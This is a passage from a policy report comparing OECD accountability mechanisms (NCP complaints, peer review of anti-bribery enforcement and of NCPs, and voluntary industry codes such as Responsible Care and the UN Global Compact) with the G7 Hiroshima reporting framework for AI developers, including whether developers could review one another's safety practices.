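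The NCP recommended changes, including measures towards a living wage, and planned to follow up after a year. By then the drivers had waited more than four years. The statement gave them no back pay or reopened accounts, because an NCP cannot order either. They did get a published finding from a government office on how a company's automated decisions affected people, which the Hiroshima arrangement does not provide for.

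Cases that reach mediation can move much faster. In April 2023 an international union federation complained to the Swiss NCP about the bank Lombard Odier, an investor in a hotel operator. The federation accused the operator of dismissing union members and of violence against strikers. The parties settled within eleven months, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape*, which covers 2024. The bank joined a statement on workers' rights and agreed to help bring other investors together, which at that point gave the hotel workers the prospect of investor pressure on their employer.

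### What complaints have achieved

Daniel and colleagues examined 250 complaints that communities, individuals and civil society groups filed between 2001 and 2015. They found some beneficial result in 35 of them, or 14%. The company or the NCP acknowledged wrongdoing in 20 cases, and the company improved its policy or due diligence in 20, with some overlap between the two groups. Conditions improved directly for the victims in three cases, and no case led to compensation. In one of the better outcomes, the Dutch agricultural company Nidera improved working conditions in its corn-seed operations in Argentina after a complaint in 2012.

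Three in 250 is a harsh measure, because the total includes complaints that were still open in 2015 and the 43% that NCPs had rejected. But the rejected complaints belong in the calculation, because a victim whose complaint fails at the initial assessment also gets no remedy.

The OECD's annual reports give a more favourable impression, partly because they use a different denominator. They state some results only as percentages, but readers can work out the numbers of cases from these.

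| All complaints to NCPs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New complaints | 56 | 120 |
| Complaints closed | 52 | 56 |
| Closed after the NCP had accepted them | 30 | 30 |
| Cases with mediation | 7 | About 12 |
| Agreements after mediation | 4 (57%) | About 3 (25%) |
| Agreements of any kind | 7 | 7 |
| Findings that a company had not observed the MNE Guidelines | 4 | 7 |
| Average length of a concluded case | 1,053 days | 883 days |

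The 2024 count of mediated cases covers only cases where the OECD knew whether mediation had taken place. The OECD has since revised that year's average case length to 1,067 days.

Companies and complainants reached seven agreements in 30 accepted cases (23%) in both years, although the success rate of mediation fell from 57% to 25%. Some of these agreements were reached without formal mediation or outside the NCP's procedure. The mediation rate probably fell because NCPs persuaded more companies to take part in mediation in 2025, including some that would previously have refused and were less inclined to settle. The numbers are also so small that a few cases can change the rate considerably. In 2023 it was 73%, or eight of eleven mediated cases.

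OECD Watch and the OECD also count different complaints. OECD Watch counts those from communities and civil society groups, while the OECD also includes those from trade unions and from individuals with grievances of their own. For 2023, the OECD reported eight agreements after mediation, while OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2023* counted three that NCPs had facilitated. For 2024, the OECD reported seven, while *State of Remedy 2024* counted three that NCPs had facilitated and one that the parties reached outside the procedure.

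The larger difference is that the OECD counts any agreement as a success, whatever it contains, while OECD Watch looks for a remedy for the people harmed. OECD Watch's *Out of 18 OECD Guidelines complaints filed in 2017* (2018) found no remedy in 13 of the 18 community and civil society cases concluded in 2017. Its *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) found that only two cases from civil society groups led to a remedy in 2018. On the most recent cases, its *State of Remedy 2025* (2026) credits many complaints with contributing to remedy and changing business practices, but finds that performance varies between countries and that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly.

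The 120 complaints filed in 2025 were more than double the previous record of 58, set in 2020. The OECD suggests that better publicity may explain part of the increase. But individuals filed 71% of the complaints, up from 23% the year before, and the number from other groups did not rise. NCPs want training on individual labour disputes and AI-generated complaints, among other subjects, so AI may have contributed to the surge by making complaints easier to write.

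Complaints from individuals are also less likely to get past the initial assessment. Among the cases closed in 2025, NCPs had accepted 39% of those from individuals and 86% of those from civil society groups. The 52 offices had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff between them, and more than a third had one full-time post or less. The average case took 695 days in 2018. Cases were shorter in 2025 than in 2024, but with so many new complaints waiting, that improvement may not last.

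### Policy change without compensation

The OECD defends this record by arguing that a case can improve a company's conduct even if the parties never agree, because the NCP can still publish recommendations and findings and follow up on them later. A better policy may also protect more people than a payment to one group of victims would. After a complaint about its races in Bahrain, Formula One made its first public commitment to respect human rights and agreed to develop a due diligence policy. The oil company SOCO promised to stop exploring in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that exploration was compatible with the park's World Heritage status.

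A published finding can also have a delayed effect. In 2022, after mediation had failed, the British NCP found that Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar producers, had readmitted a Thai company without adequate checks on alleged human rights violations in Cambodia. The NCP contacted both sides again in 2024. They resumed talks in January 2025 and reached an agreement on the underlying dispute.

Some benefits may also go unrecorded, because agreements are often confidential and can include compensation. The zero in the 2015 study therefore means only that OECD Watch knew of none.

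The evidence is weaker on whether companies do what they have promised or what NCPs have recommended. NCPs planned follow-up for 16 of the cases concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported following up on recommendations in only six cases. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of these and none in another two, and the NCP drew no conclusion in the remaining two. Even when a company changes, the complaint may not be the cause. The French NCP noted that Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, had made efforts to formalise a sustainability policy while a complaint against it was open, but Shein attracts so much public criticism that it could have had other reasons.

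Governments could give companies more reason to cooperate by attaching consequences to refusal. When a company is involved in a case, about 17% of NCPs tell the officials who decide on export credits, trade promotion and similar support. OECD Watch's *50 years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) argues that such standards need binding rules behind them, because companies have been able to disregard them and walk away from NCPs without consequence. *Business shares ten lessons learned from fifty years of responsible business conduct*, from Business at OECD, which represents companies at the OECD, recommends keeping policies proportionate and practical, and warns that a patchwork of regulations diverts resources from meaningful action.

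The record supports OECD Watch's position on companies that refuse to take part. In 2025, a company's refusal to mediate was the main reason cases ended without agreement, accounting for 39% of them. More practical guidance would do little to bring in a company that has decided not to attend. When companies are willing to talk, complaints have sometimes led to better policies, but they remain a poor way to obtain redress for past harm.

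### The 2026 guidance on AI

The OECD (2026) released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February at the India AI Impact Summit. The guidance applies the six steps to AI. It covers both the MNE Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles, connecting two standards that the Hiroshima Code only cites. All OECD members, 17 other governments and the EU support the guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website.

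The guidance is for three groups of companies. The first group supplies AI developers with inputs such as data, computing power, chips or money. The second designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and most of the practical examples are for this group. The third includes companies in any industry that use AI, from banks to manufacturers. A company can belong to more than one group. The Hiroshima Code concerns only organisations that develop advanced systems.

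Companies should look for harm throughout this chain, including harm to people who never use the finished product. For instance, workers who label training data may face low pay and distress from the material they view. The guidance excludes the mining of raw materials for hardware and the manufacture of components, because the OECD covers them elsewhere.

Companies should also consult the people their systems may affect, giving them accurate information and a chance to comment before major decisions. In the OECD's example, a developer of medical AI talks to doctors and patient groups and learns that they would rather have results they can interpret than a slight gain in accuracy. A company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to consult people about each one, so the OECD accepts more general consultation and expects consultation on specific products mainly for high-risk uses. Companies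 may protect trade secrets, but they should still try in good faith to communicate.

All of this is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law. The OECD justifies the guidance by saying that other AI frameworks cover consultation and remedy less fully. The Hiroshima Code does cover remedy less fully, but its actions on risk management, testing and public reporting resemble much of the rest of the due diligence process.

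OECD Watch, which commented on drafts of the guidance, considers the final version useful but disappointing. It welcomes the six steps, the wide range of companies covered and the emphasis on consulting affected people. It mainly objects that the OECD did not describe, with examples, the many kinds of harm AI can do to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society. The OECD chose not to rely on a fixed list because understanding of AI risks is still changing, and it referred companies to the risks described in other frameworks.

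The OECD could have published a list and revised it, since a fixed one would date quickly. Without a list, each company has more freedom to decide that an inconvenient harm is not among its priorities. The Hiroshima reporting framework has the same weakness, because a company can submit a report without naming any risk.

OECD Watch also faults the OECD for not drawing attention to governments as users, and possible abusers, of AI. NCPs have already handled complaints that raise this problem with other technologies. One was the complaint about surveillance equipment in Bahrain. Another, handled by the Norwegian NCP, was about the telecommunications company Telenor, which sold its business in Myanmar to a Lebanese investment company. In December 2025 the NCP found that Telenor had not done enough human rights due diligence, and recommended that the company continue talks on a scheme to support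 people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. A developer that sells AI to a repressive government could face similar questions, so more explicit advice from the OECD would have been valuable.

### Complaints against AI developers

A complaint against an AI developer is possible in principle, because the MNE Guidelines cover multinational companies in every sector. Every G7 country has an NCP, including the United States, where many leading developers are based. A developer from a country that does not adhere to the Guidelines can also face a complaint if it operates in one that does, as Shein did in France. The OECD intends its AI guidance to inform NCPs' decisions as well as companies' practices. Australia's NCP (AusNCP) has begun to promote the guidance to companies in its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

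It is less clear whether anyone has brought such a complaint against a developer of the most advanced models. In 2025, NCPs received 13 complaints, nearly double the historical average, about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies. The OECD's annual report does not break this figure down or name all the companies, and none of the cases it describes individually concerns a developer of advanced models. The nearest is the Uber case, which was about the company's use of algorithms on its drivers.

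Anyone who did complain would have difficulty providing evidence, because a developer's tests and internal decisions are mostly private. An NCP that interprets "substantiated" as strictly as the Mexican office did could reject the complaint before asking to see that information. If the case took the 2025 average of 883 days, the developer would probably have replaced the model in question before the NCP published its statement, though findings about the company's policies could still apply to later models.

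The NCP would judge the developer by the MNE Guidelines, not the Hiroshima Code, but the developer's public report on how it follows the code could serve as evidence. If the report described a process for finding and reducing risks, a complainant could quote the description and allege that the company had not followed the process. A more specific report would make this easier.

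## How OECD governments review one another

NCPs handle complaints about companies, and other governments examine how well the NCPs do it. This is peer review, a method the OECD also applies to economic policy, the environment, foreign aid and the fight against bribery. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a 2002 study of the OECD's practice, defines the method as the systematic examination of one state's performance by other states. The aim is to help the reviewed state make better policy and comply with standards it has accepted. The reviews of anti-bribery law are the most useful to compare with the Hiroshima arrangement, because researchers have tested whether those reviews change what companies do.

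### The steps of a review

A review starts from an agreed standard, which may be a treaty, an OECD Recommendation or a set of criteria. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *OECD and harder governance* describes six typical stages. The OECD sets up a review team, which studies the available documents, often including the government's answers to a questionnaire. The team visits the country and drafts a report. Experts from all the member countries then meet in Paris to discuss the preliminary findings. The OECD publishes the final report, and the members later check whether the government has carried out the recommendations.

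Governments describe their own performance as part of this process. In the OECD's reviews of foreign aid, for instance, the donor country first submits a self-assessment of its strengths and difficulties. Other governments then examine three to five areas of its work in depth.

The method relies on peer pressure, because nobody can fine a government for ignoring the recommendations. A government that has performed badly must explain itself to officials from other countries, and its own voters and journalists can read the report. The OECD stresses that all members go through the same exercise, so today's examiners know that others will examine them in turn.

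Comley, a former OECD delegate, is more doubtful about pressure. *Peer review in the context of regional integration* (2019) argues that pressure rarely works unless a country comes to believe the policy is in its national interest. On this view, lasting review systems depend mainly on learning and mutual support, and need trust, shared information, capable staff and legitimacy. If so, bribery abroad should be a difficult subject for peer review, because a government that overlooks it may help its own companies win contracts.

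### How a recommendation against bribery became a treaty

In 1977 the United States made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Most of their foreign competitors faced no such law at home. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) traces the OECD's work on bribery partly to a 1988 American law that required the president to open negotiations with other OECD members. A working group began meeting informally in 1989.

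The OECD first addressed foreign bribery through soft law, with a 1994 Council Recommendation that asked members to take effective measures against the bribery of foreign officials. That year the OECD also established the Working Group on Bribery, the body of government representatives that runs the reviews, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. The Council revised the Recommendation in May 1997, and governments signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention that December. The Convention took effect in February 1999 and requires each party to treat the bribery of a foreign official as a crime under its own law, even when the company pays the bribe in another country.

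Governments had reason to want more than voluntary promises. Bribery raises the cost of business for everyone, but a single company can gain from it, and a government that punishes only its own companies puts them at a disadvantage. The United States had punished its own companies for bribery since 1977, so it had the most to gain from binding other governments to do the same.

Peer review does not require a treaty. *Monitoring International Instruments against Corruption* traces the model for later reviews to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. In 1990 it adopted 40 nonbinding recommendations against money laundering, and its members agreed to evaluate one another's progress. The Hiroshima Code's voluntary status therefore does not explain why it has no peer review.

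### The review phases and uneven enforcement

The Working Group has made its reviews more demanding in stages. The OECD describes four phases:

- **Phase 1:** The examiners check whether a country's laws meet the Convention's standard.
- **Phase 2:** They assess whether the country applies those laws in practice. These reviews began in 2002.
- **Phase 3:** They concentrate on enforcement and on recommendations left over from Phase 2. The Working Group announced the schedule in December 2009 and began the reviews in 2010.
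- **Phase 4:** They again examine enforcement and unfinished recommendations, but adapt the review to the country's particular needs.

Jensen and Malesky regard Phase 3 as the turning point. Until then, a company that paid bribes had little to fear from a review, because examiners mostly discussed legislation. In Phase 3, they visited every country, and their reports described how the authorities had handled cases involving named companies. The OECD keeps an evaluation confidential until the Working Group adopts the report, then publishes it. A rule known as "consensus minus one" prevents the reviewed country from vetoing the text.

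The reports can be blunt. In Phase 3, examiners called it a "serious concern" that only one of the 28 foreign bribery referrals received by Australian police had led to prosecutions. The anti-corruption campaign group Transparency International has described the system as the "gold standard" of monitoring.

Enforcement has increased, but very unevenly. Parties to the Convention opened about 80 new investigations in the four years before Phase 3 and 150 in the four years after it began, but a handful of countries accounted for most of this activity. Transparency International rated only the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland as active enforcers, and in 2013 the OECD's Secretary-General acknowledged "little or no enforcement" in more than half of the countries. The problem remained at the time of the Working Group's 2021 report, in which 13 countries reported ongoing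 criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, according to BijzonderStrafrecht.nl's *OECD Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report*.

Drago Kos, who then chaired the Working Group, said in 2015 that members were sovereign states and "we cannot literally force them to do anything". He explained that the group's procedure relied mainly on a country's concern for its international image, so a country that cared little about its image might do little. The reviews have been good at finding and publicising weak enforcement, but have ended it less reliably.

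### Foreign investors in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky investigated whether the stricter reviews had led companies to pay fewer bribes. They could not rely on asking companies directly, because the Convention makes a bribe riskier to admit as well as to pay. A fall in reported bribery might only mean that companies had become more careful about what they told researchers.

They used a list experiment, a survey method that lets people admit to something without revealing it individually. An annual survey of businesses in Vietnam included the experiment from 2010 to 2016. The survey team randomly divided the foreign firms into two groups and asked what they had done to obtain their registration. One group saw three harmless activities: following the procedures on a website, hiring a local consulting or law firm, and looking for a domestic partner that was already registered. The other group saw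 the same list plus paying an informal charge to speed up the process. Each firm reported only how many of the activities it had done.

Firms received one of the two lists at random, so the difference between the averages estimates the share of firms that had paid a bribe. The averages were 1.629 activities for the short list and 1.882 for the long one, a difference of 0.253, or about 25% of firms. No one could tell from an answer of "two" whether a particular firm had paid.

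The precaution seems to have been necessary. When the survey asked about bribes directly, the share of firms from Convention countries that declined to answer rose from 26% before Phase 3 to 33% after it began. There was no such rise for the list question.

Vietnam suited the study because 59% of its foreign investors came from Convention countries, mainly Japan and South Korea. Most of the rest came from Taiwan, China and Singapore, which had not signed. Jensen and Malesky compared firms that had registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. Among the earlier firms, 30% of those from Convention countries had paid bribes, against 21% of the others. Among the later firms, the share was about eight percentage points lower for those from Convention countries but higher, at nearly 27%, for the others.

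They then adjusted the comparison for differences in industry, survey year, and the firms' size, ownership and location. The table gives their preferred estimates. The figures for Convention countries in the last column combine two of the published estimates.

| Firm's home country | Change compared with firms from outside the Convention | Change compared with earlier firms from the same group |
|---|---|---|
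| Outside the Convention | Not applicable | Up 14.4 points |
| In the Convention, all countries | Down 19.3 points | Down 4.9 points |
| In the Convention, no enforcement | Down 13.9 points | Up 0.5 points |
| In the Convention, some enforcement | Down 22.5 points | Down 8.1 points |

The main result, 19.3 points, combines a fall of about five points in bribery by firms from Convention countries with a rise of 14 points in bribery by other firms. Jensen and Malesky assume that without Phase 3, bribery would have risen equally in both groups. This is plausible, since Vietnam had recently joined the World Trade Organization and business there was growing quickly, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

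Bribery fell among firms whose home governments had investigated or punished somebody, but stayed about the same among firms from countries that had done neither. Jensen and Malesky attribute this to reputation, arguing that a company might fear appearing in a published review even if it had no reason to fear prosecutors at home. Their estimate for the countries without enforcement is imprecise, but a narrower comparison supports it. Bribery by Japanese and South Korean firms fell by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean firms, although neither Japan nor South Korea was actively enforcing the Convention.

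The study covers only one host country and mainly one kind of bribe. The survey also asked about kickbacks on government contracts, but only for the previous year, so Jensen and Malesky could not compare behaviour before and after Phase 3. The list experiment also does not detect bribes that firms pay through intermediaries, because hiring a consulting or law firm is one of the harmless activities on the list. If some companies responded to Phase 3 by letting a consultant pay bribes for them, this would appear in the results as an improvement. Anything else that affected firms from Convention countries around 2010 could also have contributed to the result.

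The increase among other firms is the most troubling finding. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) call it "regulatory leakage", meaning that a rule reduces bad conduct among those it covers while it increases elsewhere. *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, from the Duke Center for International Development, says the increase was large enough to offset the reduction. In an article for general readers, Jensen and Malesky suggest that Vietnamese officials may have demanded more from firms outside the Convention to make up for lost income. They leave open whether the Convention has reduced bribery worldwide. *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*, a set of slides by OECD staff, lists "engaging all major economies" among the challenges for 2025 and beyond.

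### How governments review NCPs

Reviews of NCPs assess an office's performance, so they are more like a management inspection than a check on law enforcement. They were voluntary from 2009 to 2024. The OECD's *Modalities for Peer Reviews of National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2025) sets the rules for the mandatory system, under which each NCP is reviewed about every seven years.

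Officials from two other NCPs carry out the review with help from OECD staff. They collect answers from the NCP itself, other NCPs that have worked with it, and outsiders such as companies, trade unions and civil society groups. The NCP draws up the list of outsiders, but OECD Watch and the organisations that represent business and trade unions at the OECD can propose additions. Someone with a complaint pending before the NCP can ask to answer anonymously. An NCP may not review an office that helped review it, which makes it harder for two offices to exchange favours.

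The reviewers then spend two or three days in the country and draft a report, which a working party of governments must approve. A year after publication, the NCP reports on its progress. The process takes around two years.

| Progress that NCPs reported on recommendations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NCPs reporting back | 9 | 8 |
| Recommendations | 71 | 68 |
| Fully carried out | 26 (37%) | 36 (53%) |
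| Partly carried out | 41 (58%) | 25 (37%) |
| Not carried out | 4 (6%) | 7 (10%) |

The OECD's summary of the 2024 results says that NCPs had fully or partly implemented 95% of the recommendations within a year. They had fully implemented only 37%, and "partly" can describe almost any amount of progress. The figures also come from the offices under review. The 2025 results are mixed compared with 2024, but they cover mostly different NCPs, so they do not show a trend.

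NCPs found recommendations about structure and staff the hardest to carry out in 2025, according to the OECD. An NCP can rewrite its complaint procedure or improve its website by itself, but it usually needs a minister's approval to hire people. Some reviews have still led to larger changes. Ireland and Peru, for example, created advisory boards of outside groups in 2024, as their reviewers had recommended. The OECD also reports that NCPs tend to have more staff and receive more complaints in the years after a review. That may be partly because reviews were voluntary, and governments that already took their NCPs seriously were probably more willing to invite reviewers.

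Seven NCPs were never reviewed under that voluntary system: those of Colombia, Egypt, Greece, Jordan, Mexico, Tunisia and Ukraine. The Mexican NCP rejected university tests showing arsenic in a mine's waste water, so an office whose judgement outsiders had good reason to question went unreviewed. Mandatory reviews should eventually close this gap.

Eight mandatory reviews began in 2025. Denmark and Lithuania led the review of the Dutch NCP, which handled the complaint against Uber. The OECD's *Dutch NCP is trusted and effective* (2026) notes that heavy caseloads are putting the office under pressure, and invites the Netherlands to report on its follow-up by December 2026. The Lithuanian NCP had less than one full-time post in 2025, while the Dutch one had more than three. A small NCP can evidently help review a larger one, but each NCP must supply reviewers at least twice in seven years,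 which is a considerable burden for an office as small as Lithuania's.

### The same steps in the Hiroshima framework

| Step | Peer review of an NCP | Hiroshima reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The MNE Guidelines' rules for NCPs | The Hiroshima Code |
| Subject | A government office | An organisation that chooses to report |
| Questionnaire | Answered by the NCP, other NCPs and outsiders | Answered by the organisation alone |
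| Examiners | Officials from two other NCPs | None |
| Visit | Two or three days of interviews | None |
| Debate | A working party of governments discusses the report | None |
| Published result | The examiners' findings and recommendations | The organisation's own answers |
| Follow-up | A progress report after a year | None required |

Both systems use an agreed standard, a questionnaire and publication, but these similarities are not evidence that the G7 reporting framework borrowed from OECD peer review. The OECD has used questionnaires for decades in many kinds of work, and the G7 did not mention peer review when it promised in 2023 to develop monitoring tools.

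The Hiroshima framework resembles the self-assessment in an OECD aid review, without the examination that follows. The OECD does not verify the reports, and nobody interviews a developer's staff or critics. Aid review examiners told Australia that its record was a serious concern, but the Hiroshima framework has no examiners to challenge a developer that reports testing its systems thoroughly.

### Could AI developers review one another?

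The G7 could add the missing steps by asking developers to examine one another's safety practices. The examiners would understand the technology, which many government officials do not. A company that spends money on following the Hiroshima Code also has reason to care whether its competitors do the same. Governments had a similar motive for monitoring one another's enforcement of anti-bribery laws.

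Trade secrets are an obstacle. A thorough examiner would want to see unpublished test results, security arrangements and perhaps plans for future models, all valuable to a competitor. Defenders of peer review could answer that examiners can study a company's procedures without seeing its training methods or model weights, and that they can keep details confidential. American nuclear power companies have worked roughly this way since 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams include staff from other operators, and it does not publish their detailed findings.

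The nuclear example is encouraging, but most of those companies sold electricity in separate regions and had little to gain from one another's secrets, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Keeping the findings confidential would also remove the public pressure on which OECD reviews partly depend. A compromise would be to keep the evidence confidential and publish the conclusions, much as the Working Group on Bribery keeps its evaluations confidential until it adopts a report.

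AI developers have tried something similar on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The exercise showed that direct competitors can cooperate on testing. But the models were already available to the public, so neither company had to give the other access to its unreleased systems or internal decisions.

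Rivalry could also distort the findings. An examiner might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or overlook them in the hope of the same treatment later. The rules for NCPs address the second danger by preventing two offices from reviewing each other, but this is easier with 52 offices than with a few leading developers. If two companies reviewed each developer and no pair reviewed each other, the system would need at least five participants. With only five, each company would either review or be reviewed by every other. Some leading developers are in China, outside the G7 and the OECD, and a review system that left them out could produce the kind of leakage that researchers found in Vietnam.

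Competition law is a further problem. Authorities are suspicious when competitors exchange information about prices, costs or release dates, and an agreement to delay a product for safety reasons could look like a cartel. Reasonable responses include having lawyers restrict what the examiners discuss, having an independent body collect the sensitive information, and having authorities explain in advance what they will allow. However, the more an independent body does to keep competitors apart, the more the arrangement resembles an ordinary outside audit, which might be simpler to set up.

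AI developers have the capacity that Comley says peer review requires, but not much of the trust. Peer review would probably work best for narrow technical subjects where they have little reason to hide information from one another, such as how to test for a particular danger. It seems much less suitable for deciding whether a competitor has kept its promises.

Governments could instead review one another, as they do for bribery. Examiners would ask what each G7 government had done to get its developers to report and whether anyone had checked the answers. Companies would not have to show their secrets to competitors, and officials already know the procedure. But governments promised very little in the Hiroshima Code, so they would first have to agree on what to review. They would also need to act on the findings, since in Vietnam bribery fell only among firms whose home governments had investigated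 or punished someone.

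## What voluntary company reporting achieved before AI

Companies in other industries were reporting on their own conduct before AI developers began answering the Hiroshima questionnaire. The American chemical industry started a scheme of pledges and self-assessment in 1989, the United Nations launched one for companies in any industry in 2000, and the OECD opened a reporting website for online platforms in 2022. Researchers have compared members of the two older schemes with non-members and found little sign that members behaved better. An environmental standard with outside audits has a better record, though the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

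### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for their competitors' accidents. Nash observes that American trade associations' environmental codes have appeared in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

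The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, created Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The codes covered procedures and let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

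Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limited how far rival companies could punish one another.

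King and Lenox could test the programme because a separate law required American factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions to the government, whether or not they belonged to the association. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, and weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and line of business.

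Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That method is stricter, but it can estimate the effect of membership only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

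A second comparison covered total emissions before and after the programme began. The yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about two among members, and this gap did hold under the stricter method. Members were still reducing their emissions, since the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but their pace was about the same as before.

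Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and those that joined started out dirtier. That does not obviously explain why they improved more slowly, because the worst polluters in the study generally improved fastest. A more serious possibility is that members reported their emissions more honestly than others and so looked dirtier by comparison. The programme may also have helped non-members, either because campaigners turned their attention to them or because members were supposed to check their suppliers and customers. Either effect would make Responsible Care look less effective than it was. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up. They measured only emissions, so members might have done better on accidents or worker safety.

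The results may not apply to other countries either. *Voluntary Codes*, a study of such schemes, notes that in many countries chemical companies could belong to their trade association without adopting Responsible Care.

### Why careless companies join and careful ones gain little

Economists have two standard explanations for results like these, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection here means that companies with the most to hide have the most to gain from a respectable badge. Moral hazard means that a company has less reason to make an effort once it has the badge and nobody can observe what it does. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds free riding, because each company can leave the work to others even though the whole industry suffers when it fails to regulate itself.

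An example shows how these problems reinforce each other. Suppose the public's trust is worth $10 million a year to a chemical company, and running clean plants costs $6 million. If half the members of a scheme run clean plants but outsiders cannot tell which half, each member, clean or not, gets about $5 million worth of trust. A clean company then loses $1 million and could save $6 million by giving up its efforts. As more companies do so, membership becomes worth less to everyone. If a reliable audit cost $1 million, a clean company could prove its plants were clean, receive the full $10 million and gain $3 million overall.

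King and Lenox call the effect of an unverified scheme a "smoke screen". Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders identify the bad ones. A shared code makes them look alike. It can also protect a member after an accident, because the member can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. A careless AI developer could submit a report for the same reason.

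Other scholars believe that voluntary schemes can work without penalties because members learn from one another, gradually adopt new values, and feel embarrassed when they fall behind. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year and considered shame its most effective tool, since even a closed meeting of chief executives could expose a company that was doing badly. These ideas are reasonable and resemble the learning and mutual support that Comley emphasises in peer review between governments, but learning and shame do not seem to have been enough in the case of Responsible Care.

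*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes a voluntary programme as a club whose members meet a standard and in return share a reputation that non-members cannot use. A strong programme has a demanding standard and a way to find out which members are not meeting it. If the standard is undemanding or the programme cannot enforce it, the programme is weak and membership tells outsiders little. Nobody will join unless the reputation is worth the effort of meeting the standard.

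### The United Nations Global Compact

The United Nations launched the Global Compact in July 2000. Companies that join promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. To join, a company only had to send a letter of support from its chief executive. It then had to publish a progress report every year, containing a statement of continued support, a description of practical steps and some measurement of the results. At first the steps had to cover only two of the four subjects. After a change in 2009, companies had to cover all four by their fifth year.

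The Global Compact did not verify these reports. Berliner and Prakash (2014) explain in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* that it expelled companies only for failing to report, and that until 2009 a new member could go four years without reporting before being expelled. The limit is now two years. The Compact also had a complaints procedure for "systematic and egregious abuses", but it did not publish the complaints or their outcomes on its website.

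The lack of checks was deliberate. Georg Kell, then the Compact's director, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments" and that it kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn. But the reports were not very informative. Reports from 40 large companies surveyed for the Compact's own 2008 review covered commitments and management systems more than performance.

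Berliner and Prakash examined 2,950 American companies between 2000 and 2010, of which 42 were members. They used ratings in which a firm that advises investors listed each company's "strengths" and "concerns". Most strengths were policies and programmes, such as a recycling scheme or a written human rights policy, while most concerns were actual problems, such as hazardous waste, large emissions or labour abuses by suppliers. The distinction matters because a company can adopt a policy cheaply. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), whom they cite, found that the environmental concerns were associated with real pollution but the strengths were not.

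Companies that joined already had more strengths and more concerns than the rest. To allow for this, Berliner and Prakash compared the change in each member's ratings after it joined with the change among non-members over the same years. Members gained about one strength, but also about half a concern. On this evidence, members did more of what was cheap and visible while their serious problems worsened.

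Like the study of bribery in Vietnam, this comparison assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way if neither had joined the Compact. A company that expected a scandal might have joined beforehand, and its concerns would have risen with or without membership. Berliner and Prakash tried two further methods to address this problem. In one, they matched each member with five non-members of similar size and profit. The increases in strengths and concerns both shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

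In the other, they used the number of members in a company's industry, at home and abroad, to predict whether the company would join. This works only if membership elsewhere in an industry affects a company's ratings solely by encouraging it to join. That is doubtful because campaigners who target a whole industry could lead more of its companies to join and also bring more of their problems to light. The resulting estimates are implausibly large, at five standard deviations for strengths and three and a half for concerns, so this method adds little evidence.

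Membership may also have attracted attention, since a public promise to respect human rights gives journalists a reason to investigate a company, and analysts might then record problems that had always existed. A statistical check for this found no difference in how closely analysts scrutinised members' concerns, but the estimate was very imprecise. Because the study covers only 42 members, all large American companies, it is fairly weak evidence that joining made companies worse. It is better evidence against the more optimistic studies that Berliner and Prakash review, which mostly compared members and non-members at a single point in time and looked at whether companies had policies or published reports.

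### ISO 14001 and outside audits

The International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, launched ISO 14001 in 1996. Like Responsible Care, the standard concerns management and sets no limit on pollution. A facility must review its environmental practices, write and carry out a plan, make particular people responsible, and have a way to correct problems. A company may itself declare that it follows the standard, but certification requires a third-party audit, repeated every year. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

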